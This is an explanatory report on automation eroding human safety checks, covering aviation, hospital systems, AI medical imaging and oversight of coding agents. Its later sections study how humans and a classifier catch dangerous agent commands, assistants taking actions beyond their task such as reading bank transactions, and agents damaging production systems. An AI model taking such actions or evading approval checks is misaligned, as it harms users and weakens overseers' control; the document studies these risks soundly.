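- A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the simulator found it hard to stay out of decisions for even a fixed 15-minute recovery period.
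- Nobody checks the solo pilot's work. In one simulated emergency, a pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error came to light only after the resting pilot returned.
- The solo pilot cannot leave to use the toilet. If the need becomes urgent, the aircraft may have one pilot away from the controls and another who is still half asleep.

Some of the simulator results were favorable. Crews who had to cut a rest period short dealt with an engine fire as well as other crews did, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiments also involved few pilots. More importantly, manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that were supposed to replace the second pilot, so nobody could estimate how well they would work. The conclusion was that the case for solo cruise flight remained unproven, which is weaker than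 finding it dangerous. This was still enough to keep the rule, because those who wanted to change it had the burden of proof.

In 1981 the task force could look at millions of flights by two-person jets. No airline has a comparable record with one pilot at the controls of a large jet for hours at a time. Pilots sometimes fly alone while a colleague naps, but EASA's guidance limits these naps to 45 minutes, and the proposed periods of single-pilot flying last about two and a half hours.

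EASA accepted that an equivalent level of safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency first wants better technology, including systems that manage workload and monitor the pilot's health. Earlier that year, EASA had postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Without regulatory support, Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for years, according to Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*.

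Unions want two pilots at the controls throughout every flight. *Safety Starts With 2*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". *Reduced Crew Operations*, an ALPA white paper from Cleared to Dream, estimates that 99.9994% of malfunctions in which pilots intervene do not end in an accident, and credits this to having at least two pilots. But if every flight in the count had two pilots, the figure can't show how many of those malfunctions one pilot would have handled safely.

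Fatigue is a more specific worry. Daleo (2026) reported in *Survey* that more than three-quarters of about 7,200 pilots surveyed by the European Cockpit Association, a union body, had experienced "microsleeps" on duty. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, and the association opposes smaller crews. Even so, a pilot who falls asleep today usually has a colleague in the next seat. Manufacturers could argue that planned sleep would leave pilots less tired, but Rutten and colleagues could not determine whether it would.

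A regulator can also withdraw permission it gave long ago. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

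## Hospital studies: computerized orders, bar codes and AI-read scans

Hospitals automated at different times and in different ways, and some counted deaths or errors before and after the change. Airlines, by contrast, moved to two-person crews at about the same time, which left researchers with few three-person crews to compare. Few of the hospital studies are randomized, but they follow ordinary work closely enough to show what happens to an existing check when a machine takes over part of it.

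### Ordering medicines by computer

With computerized physician order entry, doctors order drugs on a screen instead of on paper. This eliminates illegible handwriting and lets the computer warn about allergies and overdoses. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled studies that compared the two methods. Computerized ordering was associated with about half as many medication errors and preventable drug injuries as paper ordering. Most of the studies compared a hospital before and after the change, and the analysis excluded studies of children.

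An average like this can hide new kinds of error. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues described 22 ways one system made mistakes more likely. They interviewed and shadowed staff at a 750-bed teaching hospital and surveyed 261 doctors in training, 88% of those who regularly used the system.

Some doctors mistook the tablet sizes listed on the screen for recommended doses, when they were only the sizes that the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, a doctor might order 10 mg. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the screen to work out a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed.

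In other cases, staff kept an old safeguard in a place doctors no longer checked. Approval for an antibiotic usually lasted three days, so staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart on the second day. But doctors now worked mainly from the electronic chart and missed the stickers. In the survey, 83% of respondents had seen a patient's antibiotics lapse because of a late renewal.

Allergy warnings appeared only after a doctor had placed an order, and doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, but a check that doctors and pharmacists used to share was becoming the pharmacists' job alone, though no one had decided that it should.

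The survey measured how often doctors noticed these risks, not how many patients were harmed, and the researchers did not compare the software with paper orders. Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital had since stopped using it. But the software had once held as much as 60% of the market, so its faults probably affected other hospitals too.

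### Three children's hospitals

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerized ordering throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals, who often needed immediate treatment, and expected to find that the system had saved lives. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after it. After adjustment for other factors linked to death, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

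Along with its paperwork, the hospital had changed how doctors and nurses worked. Doctors used to write orders while a child was still on the way, but the new system accepted no orders until the child had arrived and staff had registered the admission. Carcillo described other delays in *Study* (2006), a newsletter report on the findings. A nurse at the bedside used to prepare an urgent drug straight from a dispensing machine. Now a doctor had to enter the order first, which could take 10 to 20 clicks, and could not add another order while the pharmacist was working on the first. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) adds that a nurse had to activate each order, and that computer work drew doctors and nurses away from the patient.

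The Pittsburgh hospital wanted to be one of the first children's hospitals to put every order through a computer, so that every order would pass the same checks. Nobody intended to relax a safety norm. But speed also protects a child at risk of dying within the hour, and staff had saved time by ordering early and preparing drugs at the bedside. They stopped doing both because neither fit the new system. Carcillo thought urgent cases should have another route, but expected the hospital to answer that, if they did, "we shouldn't have the system at all."

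The study cannot prove that the change caused the deaths. It covered only five months after the change, running from autumn into winter, although mortality was also higher than in the same months before the change. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, a letter to the journal by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), listed five changes made at the same time, including a move from a satellite pharmacy to a central one. The software was only one of the five, so even a real rise in mortality would not show that computerized ordering itself was dangerous.

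Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system in 2003, after leaders from the two hospitals met to work out what had gone wrong. In *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006) found no change in mortality in the hospital's intensive care unit over the next 13 months. Seattle had prepared standard sets of orders that doctors could enter quickly, told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face, and kept a way to get medicines outside the system in an emergency.

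Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford followed with computerized ordering in 2007. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010 that its adjusted mortality rate fell by 20% over the next 18 months, or about 36 fewer deaths than expected. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true fall could have been very small. In the hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), Longhurst stressed that this was a correlation. The hospital had also changed intensive care staffing and introduced emergency response teams during those years.

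| | Pittsburgh, 2002 | Seattle, 2003 | Stanford, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | Nearly all inpatients |
| Time after the change | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Urgent medicines | Only through the new system, with added delays | Another route available in emergencies | Reached patients about 20% sooner after the order |
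| Mortality | More than doubled | No change found | Fell by 20% after adjustment |

The hospitals studied different patients for different lengths of time, so the table is not a controlled comparison. But all three bought their software from the same company, so it is hard to attribute their results to the software alone. The most likely explanation is the speed of urgent treatment. The usual argument for computerized ordering is that it reduces harm from medication, but in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst said Stanford had seen no significant change in such harm. He suggested that faster treatment and easier access to patients' records might explain the lower mortality.

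Stanford also had more warning. Its project began in January 2006, a month after the Pittsburgh study appeared, and its managers included mortality among 32 measures that the hospital's board followed. If deaths had risen, the board could have noticed within months. In Pittsburgh, researchers discovered the rise in deaths by reviewing past records.

### Bar codes and the shortcuts around them

When a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, usually nobody is left to catch the mistake. Bar codes add a check at that moment. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and a computer compares them with the order and warns of a mismatch.

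Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied a Boston hospital while it was introducing this check. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses. Leaving aside doses given at the wrong time, the researchers counted errors in 11.5% of doses on units without bar codes and 6.8% on units with them, a reduction of about 41%, according to *Bar-code/eMAR combo reduces errors*. The electronic system made copying orders unnecessary, so copying errors disappeared.

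The study was not randomized, and The Hospitalist points out that it compared units that adopted the system early with units that adopted it late. It also counted errors that could have caused harm, rather than injuries. Still, the benefit was large, and it came from a check that nurses did not always carry out as designed.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) watched and interviewed staff at five hospitals for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* and found 15 kinds of shortcut. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristbands on doorframes, scanners and supply-room walls, or wore several on a sleeve. Some scanned one package three times instead of scanning three packages, so the system could not detect a different drug in one of the others. Many hospitals required a second nurse to confirm the name and dose of dangerous drugs, but the second nurse sometimes confirmed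 without looking.

The reasons were mostly practical. Labels were smudged or torn, wristbands were soaked or chewed, scanners ran out of power, and some drugs came without a bar code. Punishing nurses would not have fixed these problems. The computer cart was sometimes too big for the patient's room, so the nurse scanned the drug in the corridor and could not see a warning from the bedside. Other nurses did not want to wake a patient to reach a wristband.

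Computer records from four of the hospitals covered 307,698 doses given in December 2005. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of them, recording the dose without a confirming scan. Many of those doses were probably correct, since the right drug can have a label too smudged to scan. Overrides at least appear in the records, but a nurse who scans a copied wristband in the supply room leaves the same record as one who scans the one on the patient's arm. A hospital that counts only overrides will therefore miss some of its most dangerous shortcuts.

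Poon's and Koppel's findings are compatible. A check that staff apply most of the time can prevent many errors, and nurses may also have scanned more carefully than usual because Poon's observers were watching. But the shortcuts have lasted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites a newer observational study that found bar-code problems still widespread.

Hospitals sometimes let a barcode scan replace a check by a person. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology*, pharmacists at a children's hospital said scanning saved time because a colleague no longer had to verify each medicine by hand. The scanner may well be better than a colleague at confirming that the package is the right one, but it only compares the package with the order. A colleague might also notice that the order makes no sense.

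### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was in a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a colonoscopy. He was supposed to take a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, as The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) recounts. He swallowed 38½ tablets of it, had a seizure and survived. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), with the cooperation of the hospital, its staff and the boy's family. The order passed every check between the doctor and the patient:

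1. **The order form.** Because the boy weighed only 38.6 kg, the doctor first ordered by weight, in milligrams per kilogram. That came to 193 mg, and the tablets contained 160 mg, so the pharmacist asked her to enter the order again as 160 mg. She typed 160 but did not notice that the form was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The computer multiplied 160 by the boy's weight.
2. **The overdose warning.** The computer warned the doctor that the dose was too high, and she dismissed the warning. *The Overdose* (2015), a summary of articles drawn from the book, describes alerts as so common that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore them.
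3. **The pharmacist.** He also received a warning and also dismissed it. He had just asked the doctor for 160, and the new order had that number in it.
4. **The packaging robot.** A pharmacist or technician packing that many tablets would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong, as the blog Rough Type points out. The robot, which UCSF had bought for $7 million to reduce human error, packed them as ordered.
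5. **The nurse.** She thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She had worked at the hospital for ten months and wondered whether the boy was in a research program.
6. **The bar code.** She scanned the first tablet, and the computer confirmed that the dose was correct. It matched the order exactly.

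The six checks gave less protection than their number suggests because they were not independent. If they had been, and each missed one error in ten, all six together would have missed one in a million. The robot and the bar-code scanner both relied on the order, so neither could catch a mistake in it. The doctor and pharmacist both saw warnings of a kind they dismissed many times a day. Only the nurse noticed something wrong, and she took the scan as independent confirmation of the order when it only repeated it. This is automation bias, and her screen was as misleading as the one that showed the Therac-25's operator an underdose.

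UCSF could have prevented the error by setting a maximum dose that nobody could exceed. It had decided against such limits because a teaching hospital treats many patients who have rare diseases or are on research protocols. An unusual dose may be right for these patients, and their doctors would have had to keep calling the pharmacy to get around the block. The concern was reasonable, since hard limits can delay treatment, as the Pittsburgh system did. But a limit of, say, ten times the usual dose would have stopped this order and few legitimate ones.

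The hospital's automation had also removed a safeguard that nobody had written down, the pharmacy worker who would have counted the tablets. Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read* quotes a description of the error as one that "never could have happened in the age of paper". That is probably true of this exact error, but a misread zero on a doctor's paper order can also multiply a dose by ten. Wachter does not want hospitals to go back to paper. He told The Hospitalist that he was shocked to see an error of this size in such a highly computerized hospital after years of promises about computers.

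### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the same video and mark suspicious spots. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomized trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas with this help, though nobody yet knows whether finding more of the smallest growths prevents deaths.

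A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how doctors' own detection changes once they are used to the software. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centers that had introduced the software into routine work. They included only colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

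Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies (226 of 795) before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

No hospital had told these doctors to look less carefully when working alone, and each was as responsible for the result as before. They had probably come to expect the software to show them where to look, or had lost some practice at searching. But nobody assigned the two periods at random, so the patients, the season or the doctors' workload may have differed between them. Three months is a very short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so a change in attention seems more plausible, and it might be easier to reverse.

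The fall in unaided detection matters most where doctors still do some colonoscopies without AI. If the software were always available and reliable, patients might be better off overall even with less skillful doctors. A hospital can only judge this if it knows about the loss of skill, and most would not have looked for it. A single combined detection rate could hide the loss, because detection with the software could stay high while detection without it fell.

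### Replacing the second reader of a mammogram

European guidelines for breast cancer screening recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to do so because experienced readers are scarce. A screening program could let the second reading become hasty without saying so. Researchers in Sweden instead tested an arrangement that omitted the second reading for most women.

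The result could have been different, because AI can also mislead radiologists. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, pairs of radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. They detected 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had previously found. They also raised far fewer false alarms when using it. The test was artificial, since the software was set for ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer. Only a trial in a working screening program could show how AI affects detection in practice.

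The Swedish trial, called MASAI, randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as usual. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score. Two radiologists still read the mammograms of women with a high score, who were the most likely to have cancer, with the software marking suspicious areas.

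Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers that appeared either at screening or before the next screening was due, compared with 73.8% without AI, and did not cause more false alarms. An interim analysis had already shown that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to ecancer (2026).

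Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the best test of whether the new arrangement missed something dangerous. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. This is a precise way to test for an equivalent level of safety. The 20% margin is a choice, however, and anyone who considers even a 10% increase unacceptable would need a larger trial.

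The groups were about equal in size, so the published figures imply that radiologists using AI found about 29% more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by a best estimate of 12%. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the woman, and treating those does harm. Others were probably dangerous cancers caught early. It will take years of follow-up to find out how many lives, if any, the earlier detection saves.

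Even so, the people responsible for Swedish screening now know far more about what they would give up than the Polish centers did. The trial tested a specific rule change, kept a comparison group under the old rule, and measured the harm the second reader was there to prevent. In Poland, doctors' unaided performance declined although no one had proposed a change, and the decline was discovered only because researchers went back to the records.

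The new arrangement can still erode in the same way after a successful trial. MASAI's radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI, and the trial measured their performance soon after the software arrived. A radiologist who has used it for ten years, or has never worked without it, may be less likely to notice a cancer that it misses. A screening program could check for this by regularly having radiologists read a sample of mammograms without the software and comparing their results with earlier ones.

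## Experiments on people who supervise automation

The Polish colonoscopy study could not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the same months. In an experiment, researchers can present the same events to people working with and without a machine. But experiments are less realistic, because the task is usually simple and the participants have little at stake.

### Steady reliability and divided attention

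*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

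After about 20 minutes, people supervising automation whose reliability stayed constant caught substantially fewer of its failures than people supervising automation whose reliability kept changing. But when participants had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions, they caught failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or changing.

Complacency in this experiment therefore seems to be a way of dividing attention rather than laziness. People with three tasks neglected the one that a machine seemed to be doing. That is often reasonable, and it explains why Uber took a risk when it gave its remaining test-car operator a second task. A programmer who answers an agent's requests while writing something else is also dividing attention, and has little reason to look up if the agent has behaved the same way all morning. People did well when watching the automation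 was their only task, but the sessions lasted only half an hour, so this result doesn't contradict the half-hour limit that Bainbridge described.

### Following an aid that people know is fallible

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied automation bias together for several years. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on course and pressed buttons in response to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

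Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed an average of 0.2 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the aid raised their overall score from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. They got 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and 6 fewer right on the other 12. The aid is a net benefit if every event matters equally, but a net harm if a mistake on one of those 12 is more than about twice as serious as a mistake on one of the 88. An organization that counts errors without considering how serious each one is could easily miss that harm.

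The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They already expected it to make mistakes, so they would have learned nothing new from the warning to that effect that most AI products carry. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Another of Skitka's experiments suggests why people follow bad instructions. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges showed the other failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they favored neither source, and they usually followed the one described as more reliable. Skitka concluded that people who obey a wrong instruction mostly haven't looked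 at the contrary evidence, rather than having looked at it and dismissed it. A written scenario is much easier than a flight, but if the conclusion holds, showing the contrary evidence next to the request should help more than a reminder to check.

### A second person, instructions and accountability

Skitka also tested several remedies in an experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

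The second person made no detectable difference. On average, crews missed about 1.9 of the six events that the aid overlooked. If two people each missed that many independently, they would both miss only about 0.6 of the six. The pairs missed far more. One possible reason is that people make less effort when they share a task, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Another is that the copilots had 75 multiplication problems to do, as a stand-in for a real copilot's other duties. The result suggests that a second person who watches the same aid while busy with something else adds little. It doesn't discredit the two-person rule, which requires each person to consider the action separately.

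The order to verify and the on-screen prompt did not help either, but explaining the errors reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who received the explanation followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among those told only that they could verify. The explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since the explanation did not eliminate the errors, but reducing them by about a third is still worthwhile.

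In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had experienced pilots of highly computerized aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. The students who still felt responsible for the task made the fewest errors, but an organization apparently can't create that feeling just by announcing who will answer for mistakes. It is also possible that careful people are simply more likely to feel responsible.

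### A dangerous command among ordinary requests

All these experiments used aircraft tasks and the automation of the 1990s. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, which compared 1,053 paid testers with the classifier behind auto mode, used a current coding agent and far more people. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran even if the tester approved it.

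The testers caught 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%), with 137 caught by both. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier would have allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. About one dangerous command in ten would still have run.

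The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands it caught. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some harmful commands are probably hard for both to detect, so a person is a poorer backup than the overall refusal rate of 13.6% suggests.

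This arithmetic assumes that people would behave the same way with a classifier in place. They might pay even less attention, as Skitka's students did when they had an aid, or they might do better if the classifier handled the routine requests and left them a few difficult ones. Anthropic's experiment tested neither arrangement.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is what we would expect from approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which people similarly paid less attention to security warnings after seeing many of them. But fatigue explains only part of the low refusal rate, because fresh testers still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A company that only cut the number of requests might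 get its staff back to refusing 17%, but that would still be a weak safeguard.

### How far the result reaches

Developers with their own projects at risk might read more carefully than the testers, who had nothing to lose. How much more carefully is uncertain, because *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who worried more about risk did not review agents' actions more closely. Even if working developers caught four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would catch about 54%, well below the classifier's 89%.

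Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measured how often the group noticed, not how often any individual would. Perhaps 14% of people nearly always notice a dangerous command, or perhaps everyone notices one about 14% of the time. An organization could solve the problem by choosing its reviewers well in the first case, but not in the second. Showing each tester several planted commands would have distinguished the two cases.

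The experiment also has no published false-alarm rate, which would show how often the classifier stops harmless work. Without it, the catch rate means little, because a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from wrong ones. Wrong blocks cause fairly little disruption, because the agent usually looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) has a better design in this respect, because its 80 volunteers judge both unsafe and legitimate requests.

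Finally, a company that tests its own product can favor it without being dishonest, for example by choosing the kinds of commands its classifier handles well. We would learn more from an independent replication with other commands than from further analysis of these numbers.

### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic also studied real use, where people did have something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from account holders who had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 on the ten-point severity scale meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions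 with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These users chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional at the time. People who turned it on may have had safer projects, better backups or more experience with agents. They may also have switched back to manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises for changes to production infrastructure. In that case, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual approval were the better safeguard.

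Comparing only flagged sessions could also produce this gap when the modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 6 of which do serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions contain serious harm, the same percentages Anthropic reported. No one can rule this out unless the company publishes how many sessions of each kind took place and how many it flagged. For now, the comparison mildly supports the experiment but is not sufficient evidence on its own.

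### Rules that people write for themselves

Anthropic's testers judged commands one at a time. An alternative is to have people decide in advance what an agent may do, while they are calm and not busy with a task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

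One group approved or refused every action. In another, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Own rules |
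|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excess actions stopped in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between them and the group with the model was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

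The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval. The clearest example is the private-information category, where only 10 of the 35 people chose "never". No task that day required private information, so "never" would not have blocked any necessary actions there, although people could not have known that in advance. In other categories, "never" blocked 11 necessary actions.

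In the group with the model, people were again the weak point, approving nearly half of the seven excess actions, all of which the model had referred to them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with 3 of the 11 necessary actions. These people answered fewer requests than the group asked to approve every action and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but did no better. However, even the 18 requests that the other group answered in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

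An excess action can be harmless. In each group, between 84% and 100% of people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding the call lowers the groups' approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change their order.

Yan did not ask people why they approved more after writing rules. Perhaps the rules made them feel protected, so that a request seemed to have passed a test already. Some of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, but Yan found a similar gap among participants who joined before then, only 16 of whom had written rules. The day was imaginary, the bank account was not the participants' own, and the session took about 11 minutes. On the other hand, Yan had no employer or sponsor with a product to defend. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an organization can't judge such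 a safeguard by asking its users whether they feel in charge.

Yan's participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers did, but they read plain descriptions instead of commands, and more than a third of the actions they supervised were excessive. People tend to catch a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary programming, so Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to that setting.

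### From one person to an organization

People in all these experiments missed failures even though they had no product to ship or budget to protect. This is good evidence that limited attention can weaken a check without any production pressure. The experiments do not show how often limited attention is the reason a company's checks weaken.

The researchers decided in advance who would check the requests, how many that person would see and what other work they would have. In a company, managers make those decisions, which largely make up the safety norm. A manager who learns that people catch 14% of dangerous commands could drop the check, add a classifier, ask people about fewer actions or keep the agent away from production systems. Anthropic compared only two of these options, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

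Sometimes people other than the reviewer and the reviewer's manager make the decision. Anthropic chooses Claude Code's default mode, and a customer's administrator can set a different one for everyone or turn auto mode off. An administrator's setting, or Anthropic's default, can therefore matter more than how carefully a thousand users review.

A test of attention would have found nothing wrong with NASA's booster engineers, who examined the damaged seals closely. An afternoon experiment on individuals cannot reproduce the years of meetings in which the engineers moved the limit on acceptable damage.

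Researchers could in principle study organizations directly by randomly assigning teams to keep or drop a rule and counting the harm, but the experiment would have to be very large. If 1% of teams had a serious incident each year and dropping the rule doubled that rate, the experiment would need about 2,300 teams in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

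## Usage records and surveys from software teams

Without a large trial, evidence about working teams comes from surveys, the public history of open-source projects and the logs of companies that sell coding agents. These sources all cover real projects and far more work than any experiment. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But developers choose their own tools, settings and tasks, so a difference between two groups may come from who is in them or what they are working on.

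### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, ran Claude Code with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

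Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported the same figures under a heading that these users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

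Both trends could have other causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approve from the start.

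Anthropic also had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others stopped the agent because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that. The interruptions are therefore good evidence that experienced users follow the agent's work, but weaker evidence that they guard against harm.

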